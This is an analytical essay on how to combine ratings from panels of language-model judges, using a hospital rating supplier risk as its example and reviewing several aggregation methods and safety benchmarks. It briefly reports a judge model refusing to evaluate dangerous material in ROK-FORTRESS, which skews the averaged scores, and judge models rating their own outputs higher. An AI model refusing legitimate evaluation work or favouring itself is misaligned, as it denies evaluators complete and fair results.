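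These figures are probably too pessimistic. The models' errors are measured against the human rating, so any mistake in that rating shifts every model's error for that case by the same amount and makes the errors look more correlated. If the human ratings' errors had half the variance of a model's errors, a true correlation of 0.48 would appear as 0.65, and five models would be worth 1.7 raters. Either way, the hospital can't assume that models from five different brands give five independent opinions. It would do better to measure the correlation on its own audited suppliers, if it has enough of them.

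### The best model or the panel

The best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI and 2.5 on AlphaNLI, and the two were nearly equal on MNLI. Kohli accounts for the earlier success of panels by saying that Verga and colleagues compared theirs with the average judge. That explains much of the difference, since Kohli's panel also beat the average judge on MNLI, by 4.5 points (the nine judges averaged 67.5%). But Verga and colleagues' 2024 panel beat even its best member on three of the four measures in the table above.

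Differences in quality among the panel members may explain the rest. On Natural Questions, the three small judges had kappas between 0.726 and 0.749, so pooling their votes did not let much weaker judges override a better one. On SNLI, the best judge was far more accurate than the panel, and the other eight could outvote it when it was right.

However, identifying the best judge requires labelled cases, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI but only third on MNLI, with 68.3%. Anyone who chose it for its SNLI result and used it alone on MNLI would have scored 3.7 points below the panel, although both tasks involve the same question about similar sentences.

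Small samples are also poor at separating similar models. With 100 labelled cases, the difference in accuracy between two typical MNLI judges has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Telling the best judge from the second best, which was 1.7 points behind, would take roughly 3,500 cases, but picking the second best by mistake would lower accuracy only slightly. A hundred cases are enough to spot a model that is 15 points worse than the rest, and choosing such a model is the mistake a hospital most needs to avoid.

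A hospital with many labelled cases can choose a panel instead of a single model. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, even though the replacement models ranked between 11th and 32nd on their own. This fits the theory that a weaker model with different errors can improve a panel more than another strong one. But the researchers found each winning panel by searching through thousands of possible panels, and they measured its accuracy on the same cases they had used for the search. Some of the gain is therefore luck, and it would probably be smaller on new cases.

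### Median and trimmed mean

The median and the trimmed mean are the simplest alternatives to the mean, and both limit the influence of extreme scores. To get a trimmed mean, the hospital drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. For the records supplier, this gives 5.67, between the mean of 5.6 and the median of 6.

The trimmed mean and the median both protect against an occasional absurd score. If a software fault turned model E's 8 into an 80, the mean would jump to 20, while the other two would stay the same. But both are less precise than the mean when raters' errors are independent and normally distributed. With five such raters, the variance of the median is about 43% larger than that of the mean, and the variance of the trimmed mean is about 14% larger.

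Neither the trimmed mean nor the median helps when most of the panel is wrong in the same direction. In the supplier study, the professionals rated the software inventory 5.5, while the models' mean was 4.26, their trimmed mean 4.10 and their median 3.6. Only the two highest model scores were close to the professionals' rating, and the median does not depend on how high those scores were.

The choice of rule for combining scores hardly matters when the models agree. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of three models that scored diagnoses, clinical reasoning and patient safety in 300 hospital cases. The researchers used the mean because the median offered no clear advantage. The jury was consistently stricter than the human experts, and the researchers later calibrated it against 300 expert scores. With three raters, dropping the highest and lowest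 scores leaves only the median, so a trimmed mean would have given the same result as the median.

### Weights based on accuracy

A hospital with labelled cases can give accurate models more weight. Kohli weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy, using different cases to set the weights and to test them. This raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on MNLI but made no difference on SNLI, AlphaNLI or RewardBench.

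This is because the judges' accuracies on MNLI range only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights are nearly equal. Even the four most accurate judges have a combined weight of 2.78, less than the other five's 3.30, so the side with more judges always wins when the panel splits between two labels. The weights can only matter when the judges spread their votes over all three labels. Weights this similar would also barely change an average of scores.

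Weights make more difference if the panel contains poor raters, but leaving those raters out may work about as well. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tests a method that selects and weights the models in a jury separately for each case. When rating how complete summaries were, the jury agreed with human raters clearly better than a plain average of all the models did (p = 0.001). Its advantage over a plain average of only the best models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

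Choosing weights by correlation as well as accuracy can in principle do much more. Suppose two models underrate risk when a questionnaire is long, the second by twice as much as the first. For a long questionnaire from a supplier with a true risk of 6, the first gives 5 and the second gives 4. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the effective number of raters is 1, and their average of 4.5 is further from the true risk than the first score alone. But twice the first score minus the second is 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, the true risk, and the same weights work for a questionnaire of any length.

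So Kohli goes too far in arguing that no weighting scheme can extract more than the effective number of votes, because that number describes an equally weighted panel. But to choose weights of 2 and −1, the hospital would have to know that the second model's bias is twice as strong as the first's. These weights also magnify any independent error in each model, producing ten times as much variance from that source as a simple average.

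Kohli's own results are inconsistent in the same way. A rule that used the correlations between the judges' errors made up 21%, or about 1.4 points, of the shortfall on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

### Dawid-Skene estimation

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates each rater's reliability without labelled cases. Suppose the hospital's models answer only "review" or "pass". The method first treats the majority's answer for each supplier as provisionally correct, which sorts the suppliers into two groups. It then counts how often each model answers "review" in each group. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each supplier needs a review, and repeats the last two steps until the probabilities settle.

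This lets one model's vote count for more than the same vote from another. If model P outputs "review" for 90% of the risky suppliers and 40% of the safe ones, its "review" multiplies the odds that a supplier is risky by 2.25. If model Q outputs it for 50% of the risky ones and 5% of the safe ones, its "review" multiplies the odds by 10. A majority vote would count the two answers equally.

Dawid-Skene estimation assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is known. If three of five models make the same mistakes, they form the initial majority, so the method treats their shared errors as correct answers and rates them as more reliable than the other two. On MNLI, the method reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. It raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI and made practically no difference on SNLI and RewardBench.

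### Models of shared error

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, drop the assumption of independence. Their method treats each judge's score as a mixture of the quality to be measured, hidden influences that affect several judges (such as text length), and the judge's own noise. In the long-questionnaire example, it would try to learn from the scores alone that both models respond to length.

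The method starts with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a zero entry in this inverse means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are known. The method splits this inverse into two parts. One contains a few direct links between particular judges, such as those between near-copies. The other describes a small number of hidden factors that each affect many judges. The method treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each judge by how strongly its scores reflect that factor.

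This version, CARE-SVD, suits numerical scores. A second version, CARE-Tensor, is for yes-or-no answers and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are roughly independent once the hidden factors are known, then uses the pattern of scores across the groups to separate quality from the other influences.

Zhao and colleagues tested both on panels of 11 to 20 small models. On six scoring tasks, CARE-SVD reduced the average error by 5% to 33% compared with plain averaging. The mean of the six reductions is 15%. The paper gives 17.4% because it adds up errors measured on different scales, which lets one task with much larger numbers dominate the result. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote. Relative to averaging, the reduction on the same task is 9%.

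The results for labels and preferences, as percentages of correct answers, are more mixed:

| Task | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Better of two answers (PKU) | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer of two answers (PKU) | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP preferences | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
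| Summaries | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six tasks, by a mean of 5.5 points. CARE-SVD beat it on three and lost on three. Dawid-Skene estimation beat the plain average on two tasks, and on the two PKU tasks it scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The approach's main weakness is that it assumes quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If all the hospital's models responded more strongly to the length of a questionnaire than to the risk, the method would treat length as risk and give the most weight to the models with the worst bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the results against a small set of human-rated cases, but this means that labels are needed again.

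Covariances also stay the same when every score moves up or down by a constant, so they can't reveal a shared offset. The method would have almost no variation to analyse in the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, where five models gave virtually every answer a perfect score for avoiding bias.

### Reliability learned from comparisons

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate reliability from comparisons instead of scores. They build on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each case a strength s and sets the probability that a judge prefers case i to case j at

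$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The BT-sigma version divides the difference in strength by a number σ specific to each judge. If one supplier's risk is 1 higher than another's, a judge with σ = 0.5 should put the chance that the first is riskier at 88%, a judge with σ = 1 at 73%, and a judge with σ = 4 at 56%. A judge that always answers close to 50%, or whose answers contradict one another, gets a large σ and has little influence on the ranking.

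Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and the researchers average the two answers to cancel any preference for the first position. Without needing human labels, the method then searches for the strengths and values of σ that together make all the judges' answers most probable.

The main test used 100 news articles with sixteen machine-written summaries each, and eight fairly small judges. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

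| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the judges' preferences | 45.15 |
| Bradley-Terry model, equal reliability | 49.40 |
| BT-sigma | 50.50 |
| Best single judge, with Bradley-Terry | 50.40 |

BT-sigma gains 5.35 points over plain averaging, but 4.25 of those points come from fitting a single consistent ranking, which requires no estimate of reliability. Learning the judges' reliability adds the other 1.1 points and brings the panel level with its best member. On a set of chatbot dialogues, the total gain was about 5.2 points, of which 1.3 came from learning reliability. Matching the best judge without knowing which one it is would still be useful to a hospital with no labelled cases.

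BT-sigma mostly measures consistency. A judge is inconsistent if it rates supplier X as riskier than Y, Y as riskier than Z, and Z as riskier than X. The estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.90 with the absence of such cycles and at 0.72 with the judges' agreement with people. A model that always rates the longer questionnaire as safer would be perfectly consistent despite this bias. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias shared by most of the judges can survive in the combined ranking.

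The method also needs the probabilities behind a model's answers, which many commercial providers don't release. Comparing every pair of 100 suppliers in both orders takes 9,900 questions per model. Like any method based on comparisons, it only ranks the suppliers.

### Why some studies find gains and others don't

Kohli concludes that better rules for combining scores hardly help, because established rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent voting would achieve. Zhao and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both report clear gains. Part of the disagreement comes from how improvement is measured. On AlphaNLI, Dawid-Skene estimation removed 7% of the panel's errors, which sounds like a modest success, but the same result can be described as leaving 90% of the gap to independent voting, a level real judges can't reach.

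The yardstick can't explain all of the difference in results, since CARE-Tensor made 41% fewer errors than plain averaging on the summaries. The panels also differed greatly. Kohli's judges were large models with similar accuracies, so weights had little to correct. The judges in the CARE tests had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and one of the eight judges in the BT-sigma test gave scores that had almost no correlation with people's on two of the four criteria. A rule that learns to ignore bad judges helps more on such a panel, though a hospital could get some of the same benefit by leaving them out.

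The studies also use different baselines. Kohli includes the best single judge, which beat every stable rule on three of the four tasks. The main results for CARE don't include one, so it is unclear whether the method would beat a well-chosen single model. The comparison with plain averaging may also favour CARE. For yes-or-no tasks, the plain average used a fixed cut-off of 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 9. If the small judges tended to score too high or too low, adjusting the cut-off using a few labelled cases might have produced some of the same improvement. There is a hint of this in the test on toxic comments, where even Dawid-Skene estimation, which ignores shared errors, gained 4.5 points.

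Picking the best single judge and setting accuracy weights both require labelled cases, while Dawid-Skene estimation, CARE and BT-sigma do not. For someone with no labels, the fair baseline for these three methods is a plain average or a model picked by reputation. If a hundred labelled cases are available, the fair baseline is a recalibrated average or a recalibrated single model, but neither the CARE nor the BT-sigma experiments include a recalibrated average of scores.

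Evidence from essay marking, which also uses rubrics, is inconclusive too. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 523 combinations of prompt and settings across 15 models on 631 German student answers. Replacing one human marker with the best combination maintained or improved agreement between markers on 91 of 103 criteria. This result comes from the best single combination of model and prompt, chosen using human marks, so it doesn't measure what averaging adds. The paper also cites earlier work in which an ensemble was not enough on its own, but combining two models with opposite biases improved the results.

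A hospital would also have little data for the methods that learn from the scores themselves. The covariance matrix of five models has 15 separate entries, and with thirty suppliers each entry would be a rough estimate. Weights calculated from such estimates can easily be worse than equal weights.

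## Averaged model scores in published benchmarks and risk indices

Published assessments that use several models as judges mostly combine their answers by a plain mean or a majority vote. The ones below rate AI systems or occupations, not suppliers, but they show how people use panels in practice and how much of the working they disclose. Wide use doesn't show that averaged scores are accurate, and the human checks published with these assessments vary a lot in quality.

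### Majority votes in FORTRESS

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems refuse requests for dangerous help, such as with explosives or fraud. Experts wrote its 500 public prompts to trick a system into helping. For each prompt, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it contains instructions for an attack.

Three judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question. A reply's harm score is the percentage of questions to which most judges answer "yes". The average risk score is the mean harm score over all prompts, so it does not average the judges' answers.

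Suppose three judges answer five questions about a reply. All three answer "yes" to the first, and each also answers "yes" to one other question, a different one for each judge. Each judge alone would give a harm score of 40%, so the mean would also be 40%. But only the first question has a majority of "yes" answers, so the FORTRESS score is 20%. If two judges answered "yes" to every question and the third to none, the mean would be 67% and the FORTRESS score 100%.

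Knight and colleagues compared the judges' answers with human labels. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "yes" answers that match the human labels, and recall is the share of human "yes" labels that the judge also gave. The last column is based on recall divided by precision, which is the number of "yes" answers a judge gives for each human "yes".

| | Precision | Recall | "Yes" answers compared with humans |
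|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.75% | 96.27% | 7.3% more |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.90% | 91.19% | 1.8% fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.42% | 91.42% | 1.1% fewer |
| Majority vote | 92.03% | 93.94% | 2.1% more |

The vote has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.98, and o3 alone scores 92.90. Knight and colleagues argue that combining model families makes the results more reliable, but a gain of 0.08 points is weak support. The vote mainly corrects o3's tendency to answer "yes" too often, but it misses 6.1% of the harmful content, compared with 3.7% for o3, so a tester who worries most about missed dangers might prefer o3.

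The paper also reports that on weapons of mass destruction and explosives, the vote agreed with people 0.8 percentage points more often than the best single judge did. But the best judge it names is GPT-4o, which isn't on the panel, so it is unclear which judges produced this figure.

The public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, adds private prompts and gives slightly different scores from the paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 12.96 on the leaderboard and 14.09 in the paper. The leaderboard gives each system one average risk score, without a breakdown by judge. All three judges are also rated, and o3 has one of the lower risk scores, at 16.01. The leaderboard doesn't show whether o3's own votes lowered that score. Under majority voting, they could have changed the result only on questions where the other two judges disagreed.

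The leaderboard still lists the same three judges from 2025, although it now includes systems released in 2026, such as Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6. Using the same judges keeps old and new scores comparable, but the paper's human check dates from 2025, so it doesn't show how well the judges assess replies from the newer systems.

### The best of 2,024 panels

Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark to Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). They tested 24 judge configurations, using 12 models with different reasoning settings. They compared the majority vote of each of the 2,024 possible three-judge panels with human labels for 1,489 questions about replies. Two people labelled each question and agreed 94% of the time.

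| Language and setting of the prompts | Best panel | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English, United States | Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, o4-mini | 0.882 |
| Korean, United States | K-EXAONE, Kanana 2, o4-mini | 0.810 |
| English, Korea | HyperCLOVA X, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.852 |
| Korean, Korea | GPT-5.2, HyperCLOVA X, Solar Open | 0.855 |

A different panel did best on each set of prompts. The panel that did best on the original English prompts fell to 0.754 on the Korean prompts set in Korea. A hospital that tests its panel on English questionnaires can't assume it will work as well on others.

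Lee and colleagues chose HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2 for all four versions. This panel had the best overall F1 score, 0.831, but o4-mini alone reached 0.823. Some of that small lead is probably due to luck, as in the panel search by Li and colleagues.

The test also showed that models may refuse to judge dangerous material. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge (0.824), but it gave usable verdicts for only 77.4% of the material because it refused to judge the rest. When a judge on a panel refuses a case, the average comes from the remaining judges. If three judges would give a reply 4, 6 and 8, the average is 6, but if the judge who would give the 8 refuses, it falls to 5. The most alarming replies could therefore get scores that are too low. The panel that Lee and colleagues chose had no missing verdicts.

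The final score also gives each question a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how dangerous the information is. With one question of weight 3 and one of weight 1, a reply that contains only the content described in the first scores 75% instead of 50%. The weights depend partly on Gemini 3 Pro, which sorted the questions into types of harm. Its agreement with the human consensus (a kappa of 0.59) was about the same as the agreement between two people (0.57). Because only Gemini did this sorting, a vote among the three judges can't correct its mistakes.

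### HELM Safety's average over tests

In *HELM Safety* (Stanford University, 2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues assembled five existing safety tests and ran them on 24 models. They wanted standard results because developers had been reporting different tests, or none. Language models score the replies in four of the tests. The fifth, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions about social bias, so it doesn't need a model to score the answers.

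Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) uses the results to compare AI developers. Its average score is the mean of the five tests:

| System | HarmBench | Mean of the other four tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
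| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench, a test of how systems respond to harmful requests, accounts for most of the differences in the average score, because all six systems do almost equally well on the other four tests. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how HELM scores HarmBench. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a catalogue of test data, explains that HELM uses direct requests for each harmful behaviour and its own safety classifier. The original test disguises the requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier, so two scores labelled "HarmBench" may not be comparable.

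According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, which covers another of the five tests, the published data for the newer release, 1.17.0, include individual results for 81 systems and the intermediate judge ratings. Anyone can use such data to check whether one judge scores differently from the rest, which isn't possible when a comparison of developers gives only a single average.

### Two benchmarks of harm to animals

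*Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) presents a set of more than 3,000 questions for testing whether language models' answers put animals at risk. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each answer increases the risk, decreases it or leaves it unchanged.

In an online discussion, the developers said they had seen models score themselves higher, which was a reason not to trust a single judge. They had no breakdown by judge at the time but agreed that testing other panels would be useful. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in two of their five models.

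Systems on the panel keep an advantage even after averaging. If each of three equally weighted judges overrates its own answers by 0.3 points, each gains 0.1 points over any system that isn't on the panel. Leaving out the self-scores would favor the strictest judge's own system, because only the two milder judges would then score it. The developers could correct for this if they knew how strict each judge was relative to the others, which again requires separate scores from each judge.

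Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* is a separate benchmark with different questions and developers, though it was called the Animal Harm Benchmark until May 2026. Each judge marks an answer 0 or 1 on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it acknowledges evidence that animals feel pain. The software averages the marks for each criterion across judges, then combines the criteria using weights. A panel is optional, and a single default model does all the scoring if the user names no judges. Two people could therefore report ANIMA scores for the same system from entirely different raters.

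The documentation gives overall scores of 0.639, 0.644, 0.680 and 0.782 for four systems without naming the judge. A different judge could easily reverse the order of the first two. The documentation also defines a score of 1 as failing a criterion, but elsewhere treats high scores as good. Its public change log helps users decide which scores they can compare, because it records new questions, a revised prompt for the judges and a cut in the default number of runs from ten to five.

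As a check, the developers give the rated system the scoring criteria in advance and see how high it can score. This shows that high scores are possible, but not that the judges are right.

### Occupations rated by six models

In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations in the O*NET occupational database. Each model rated, from 0 to 5, how much risk an expert would add by using a language model for the task and how much time or money this would save. The researchers took the unweighted mean of the six models' ratings for each task, then averaged the task scores within each occupation, giving more weight to important, relevant and frequent tasks.

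| Model | Mean reward | Mean risk | Reward minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 3.61 | 2.22 | 1.39 |
| Grok-4 | 3.95 | 2.66 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 3.72 | 2.51 | 1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.48 | 2.36 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.86 | 3.21 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.79 | 3.63 | 0.16 |
| All six | 3.74 | 2.77 | 0.97 |

The models give similar reward ratings, but their mean risk ratings differ by up to 1.41 points. On average, the rewards barely exceed the risks in Gemini's ratings but clearly exceed them in Qwen's. Chawla and colleagues tuned the prompt extensively to maximise agreement between the models, so the ratings would probably have differed more without that tuning.

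The paper tests whether its conclusions hold despite this disagreement, but it changes only the reward ratings, by one standard deviation across models. The risk ratings vary more. For penetration testers, who look for security holes by attacking systems, the mean risk is 3.85 and the mean reward is 3.56. Lowering the risk by its standard deviation of 0.61 would put it below the reward. The paper finds that reward robustly exceeds risk in 20 occupations. If the risk ratings are raised by one standard deviation instead of changing the reward ratings, reward still exceeds risk in 16 of them.

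Six human experts each reviewed 90 tasks and agreed with the average risk score 92.6% of the time. But they saw the models' average and a summary of the models' reasons before answering, and could only agree, partially agree or disagree. Someone who would have rated a task 4 might well accept an average of 3.5. Measuring an offset requires people to give their own scores, as the hospital's auditors did for the suppliers.

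Chawla and colleagues also compared reward minus risk with an independent survey of workers. This surplus was smaller for tasks that workers considered uncertain or requiring more expertise. This is better evidence because the workers hadn't seen the models' scores, but it supports only the models' ordering of tasks, not the level of their risk ratings.

### What happens when one judge is replaced

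Publishing each judge's scores matters most when the panel changes. Suppose the hospital uses judges H, J and K to rate four other suppliers from 0 to 10, and reviews any supplier that averages at least 6. The provider then withdraws K, and the hospital replaces it with N, which scores every supplier exactly 2 points higher than K did.

| Supplier | H | J | K | N | Average with K | Average with N |
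|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.33 | 7.00 |
| Pharmacy | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Cleaning firm | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.33 | 6.00 |
| Caterer | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 | 4.67 |

Every average rises by 2/3 of a point, and the number of suppliers to review rises from one to three, although nothing about the suppliers has changed. Their order stays the same if the hospital rescores all four. But if it rescores only the cleaning firm, whose contract is up for renewal, that firm's new average of 6.00 is higher than the pharmacy's old 5.67, even though both panels rate the pharmacy as riskier.

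The result of a majority vote also depends on which judges are on the panel. If each judge votes for a review when it gives a score of 6 or more, the panel with K selects the laboratory and the pharmacy, while the panel with N selects those two and the cleaning firm.

In a panel of n judges, replacing one with a model that scores d points higher raises the average by d/n, so a single replacement changes the average less in a larger panel. Even with six judges, it can reverse a close result. If Chawla and colleagues replaced Qwen with a model that rated risk as high as Gemini does, the average risk would rise by about 0.24 points. Assuming the same rise in every occupation and unchanged rewards, the risk score for health informatics specialists would go from 3.58, slightly below their reward score of 3.71, to about 3.82, slightly above it.

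A new version of an existing judge can have the same effect. If the hospital publishes only averages, the rise looks like a real increase in risk. If it also publishes each judge's scores, readers can see that H and J gave the same scores as before and that the whole increase comes from N. If the hospital has K and N score the same suppliers before K becomes unavailable, it can recalibrate N by subtracting 2 points, which in this example restores the old averages exactly. Chawla and colleagues provide every model's ratings for every task, so other researchers can recalculate the results with any subset of the six models.

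## Differences of perspective that an average hides

Suppose five models rate two more suppliers, a laundry and a company that transcribes doctors' dictations. All five give the laundry a 5, while the transcription company gets 3, 3, 3, 8 and 8. Both average 5. If the hospital reviews only suppliers with an average of 7 or more, it will review neither, even though two models rated the transcription company 8. Using the median would make the transcription company look even safer, with a score of 3, and a majority vote would also pass both companies.

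### Four reasons for a split

The two 8s may be due to chance, in which case the same models would often return lower scores in another run. Or those two models may score every supplier about 5 points higher than the other three do. The mean is a sensible summary in both cases, provided the hospital corrects any such offset first.

The models may also have used different information. Suppose the questionnaire mentions once, in the middle of a long answer, that the transcription company sends recordings to a subcontractor, and two models take this into account while three overlook it. The mean is then a poor summary, because adding more models that overlook the subcontractor would lower the average without making the recordings any safer.

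All five models may instead have taken the subcontractor into account but applied different standards. Three might treat a signed confidentiality agreement as sufficient, while two might require the hospital's own approval. The mean is then a compromise between the two standards, which may or may not make sense for the decision.

| Cause of the split | How the hospital can check | What to do with the scores |
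|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run each model again | Average the runs |
| Offset | Compare the models on suppliers with known ratings | Recalibrate, then average |
| Different information | Show all five models the same passage and ask again | Use the new scores |
| Different standards | Read the explanations that remain after the other checks | Decide which standard applies |

When the question is repeated, a prompt that presents the subcontractor as a problem may itself raise the scores. If a neutral prompt raises the three low scores to 7 or 8, the models had probably overlooked the passage. If the scores stay at 3, different standards are the more likely explanation, though a model may also have read the passage and misunderstood it.

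### What three psychiatrists disagreed about

The best evidence on differing standards comes from human experts, because researchers can interview them about their scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had written to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. After a 90-minute session on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

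Their main measure of agreement, an intraclass correlation, is the same quantity as dependability, with people as the raters:

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

By the usual formula, it would take an average over 42 such psychiatrists to reach a dependability of 0.8 on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger panel would not address the real problem, because the psychiatrists applied different clinical frameworks. One put safety first and asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Another asked whether the person would feel understood enough to seek help. The third asked whether the answer would suit people from different cultures and circumstances.

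The clearest case is the boundaries factor, which measures how well an answer conveys the limits of an AI system. The culturally oriented psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. That psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the culturally oriented one gave 163 of those a 2.

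Most of this disagreement is an offset of 1.69 points. The usual correction, adding 1.69 to the stricter psychiatrist's scores, would remove that psychiatrist's objection that nearly all the answers lack a proper disclaimer. Plain averaging keeps the objection, but only as a nearly equal deduction from every answer, so it has little effect on which answers rank highest. An offset is an error if there is a reference rating to compare it with, but here the experts' opinions are the reference, and the offset reflects one expert's opinion.

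Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries. Alpha measures agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. They conclude that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a constant gap between raters can produce a negative alpha by itself. If one rater always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never disagreed about which of two answers was better.

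The interviews explain the boundaries scores well, but the case for three incompatible frameworks is weaker on the other factors. Only one rater represents each framework, so the framework's effect is hard to separate from that rater's severity. Nobody rated an answer twice, so the amount of chance variation is unknown. The paper is also inconsistent about the two harm scales. Its methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but its results section treats the culturally oriented psychiatrist's means of 4.73 and 4.78 as signs of great concern about harm. If the methods section is right, this psychiatrist considered the answers less harmful than the others did, which doesn't fit a consistently strict outlook.

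Experts do disagree most about the most dangerous cases, but the difference is modest. Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD.

Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and the psychiatrists' ratings were almost evenly split. In the article, Jafari advises, "Preserve the disagreement. Don't average it away." The poll suggests that the disagreement isn't due only to three unusual raters, but it can't show why the psychiatrists disagreed.

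Experts don't always disagree this much. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians using a rubric called VERA-MH to rate how chatbots handle suicide risk agreed most of the time. But they disagreed in 34% of cases on "Guides to Human Care", which resembles deciding when an AI should refer someone to a professional. Precise definitions may therefore settle many disagreements and leave a few that depend on what people think an AI should do.

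In *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (2024), three experts rated a chatbot's answers to 100 questions from 1 to 10. On consistency in critical situations, their averages were 7.2, 5.0 and 1.6. The mean of 4.6 makes the chatbot look mediocre, but one expert rated it close to the worst possible. The same expert gave it 10.0 for following practice guidelines, the highest mark of the three, so subtracting a constant to correct for strictness would not remove the disagreement. The published table includes each expert's average and the standard deviation, so readers can see the split.

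### Information that changes the score

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues show how much a score can depend on information about the user, even when the rater stays the same. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in response to ordinary questions. A single language model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again with a profile of a particular user. Professionals in health care and finance wrote the profiles, but no human expert checked the scores.

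One example in the study is advice on how to get in shape for a big event. The answer recommends a moderate calorie deficit, which is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Answers scored about 5 without a user profile, and the same answers scored about 3 for highly vulnerable users. This drop appeared for all three models on both topics.

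A score for a generic user hides the greater risk to highly vulnerable users, and so does an average over users. Across both topics and all three models, the mean safety scores were about 5.4 for users with low vulnerability, 4.5 for those with medium vulnerability and 3.0 for those with high vulnerability. These average 4.3, which is "moderately safe" on the study's scale. Adding more models to the panel would not help if none of them had any information about the user.

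The direction of the change is plausible, but the study doesn't prove that 3 is the right score. A profile full of debts and illnesses may lead a model to lower its score more than the danger justifies, and Kempermann and colleagues advise caution about the exact numbers. The hospital faces the same problem with its suppliers, because identical answers about backups mean something different for a company that stores patient records than for one that prints canteen menus. Its prompt should therefore describe what the supplier will have access to.

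### Whether different models have different perspectives

A panel of models can only represent several perspectives if its members differ in more than their offsets. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

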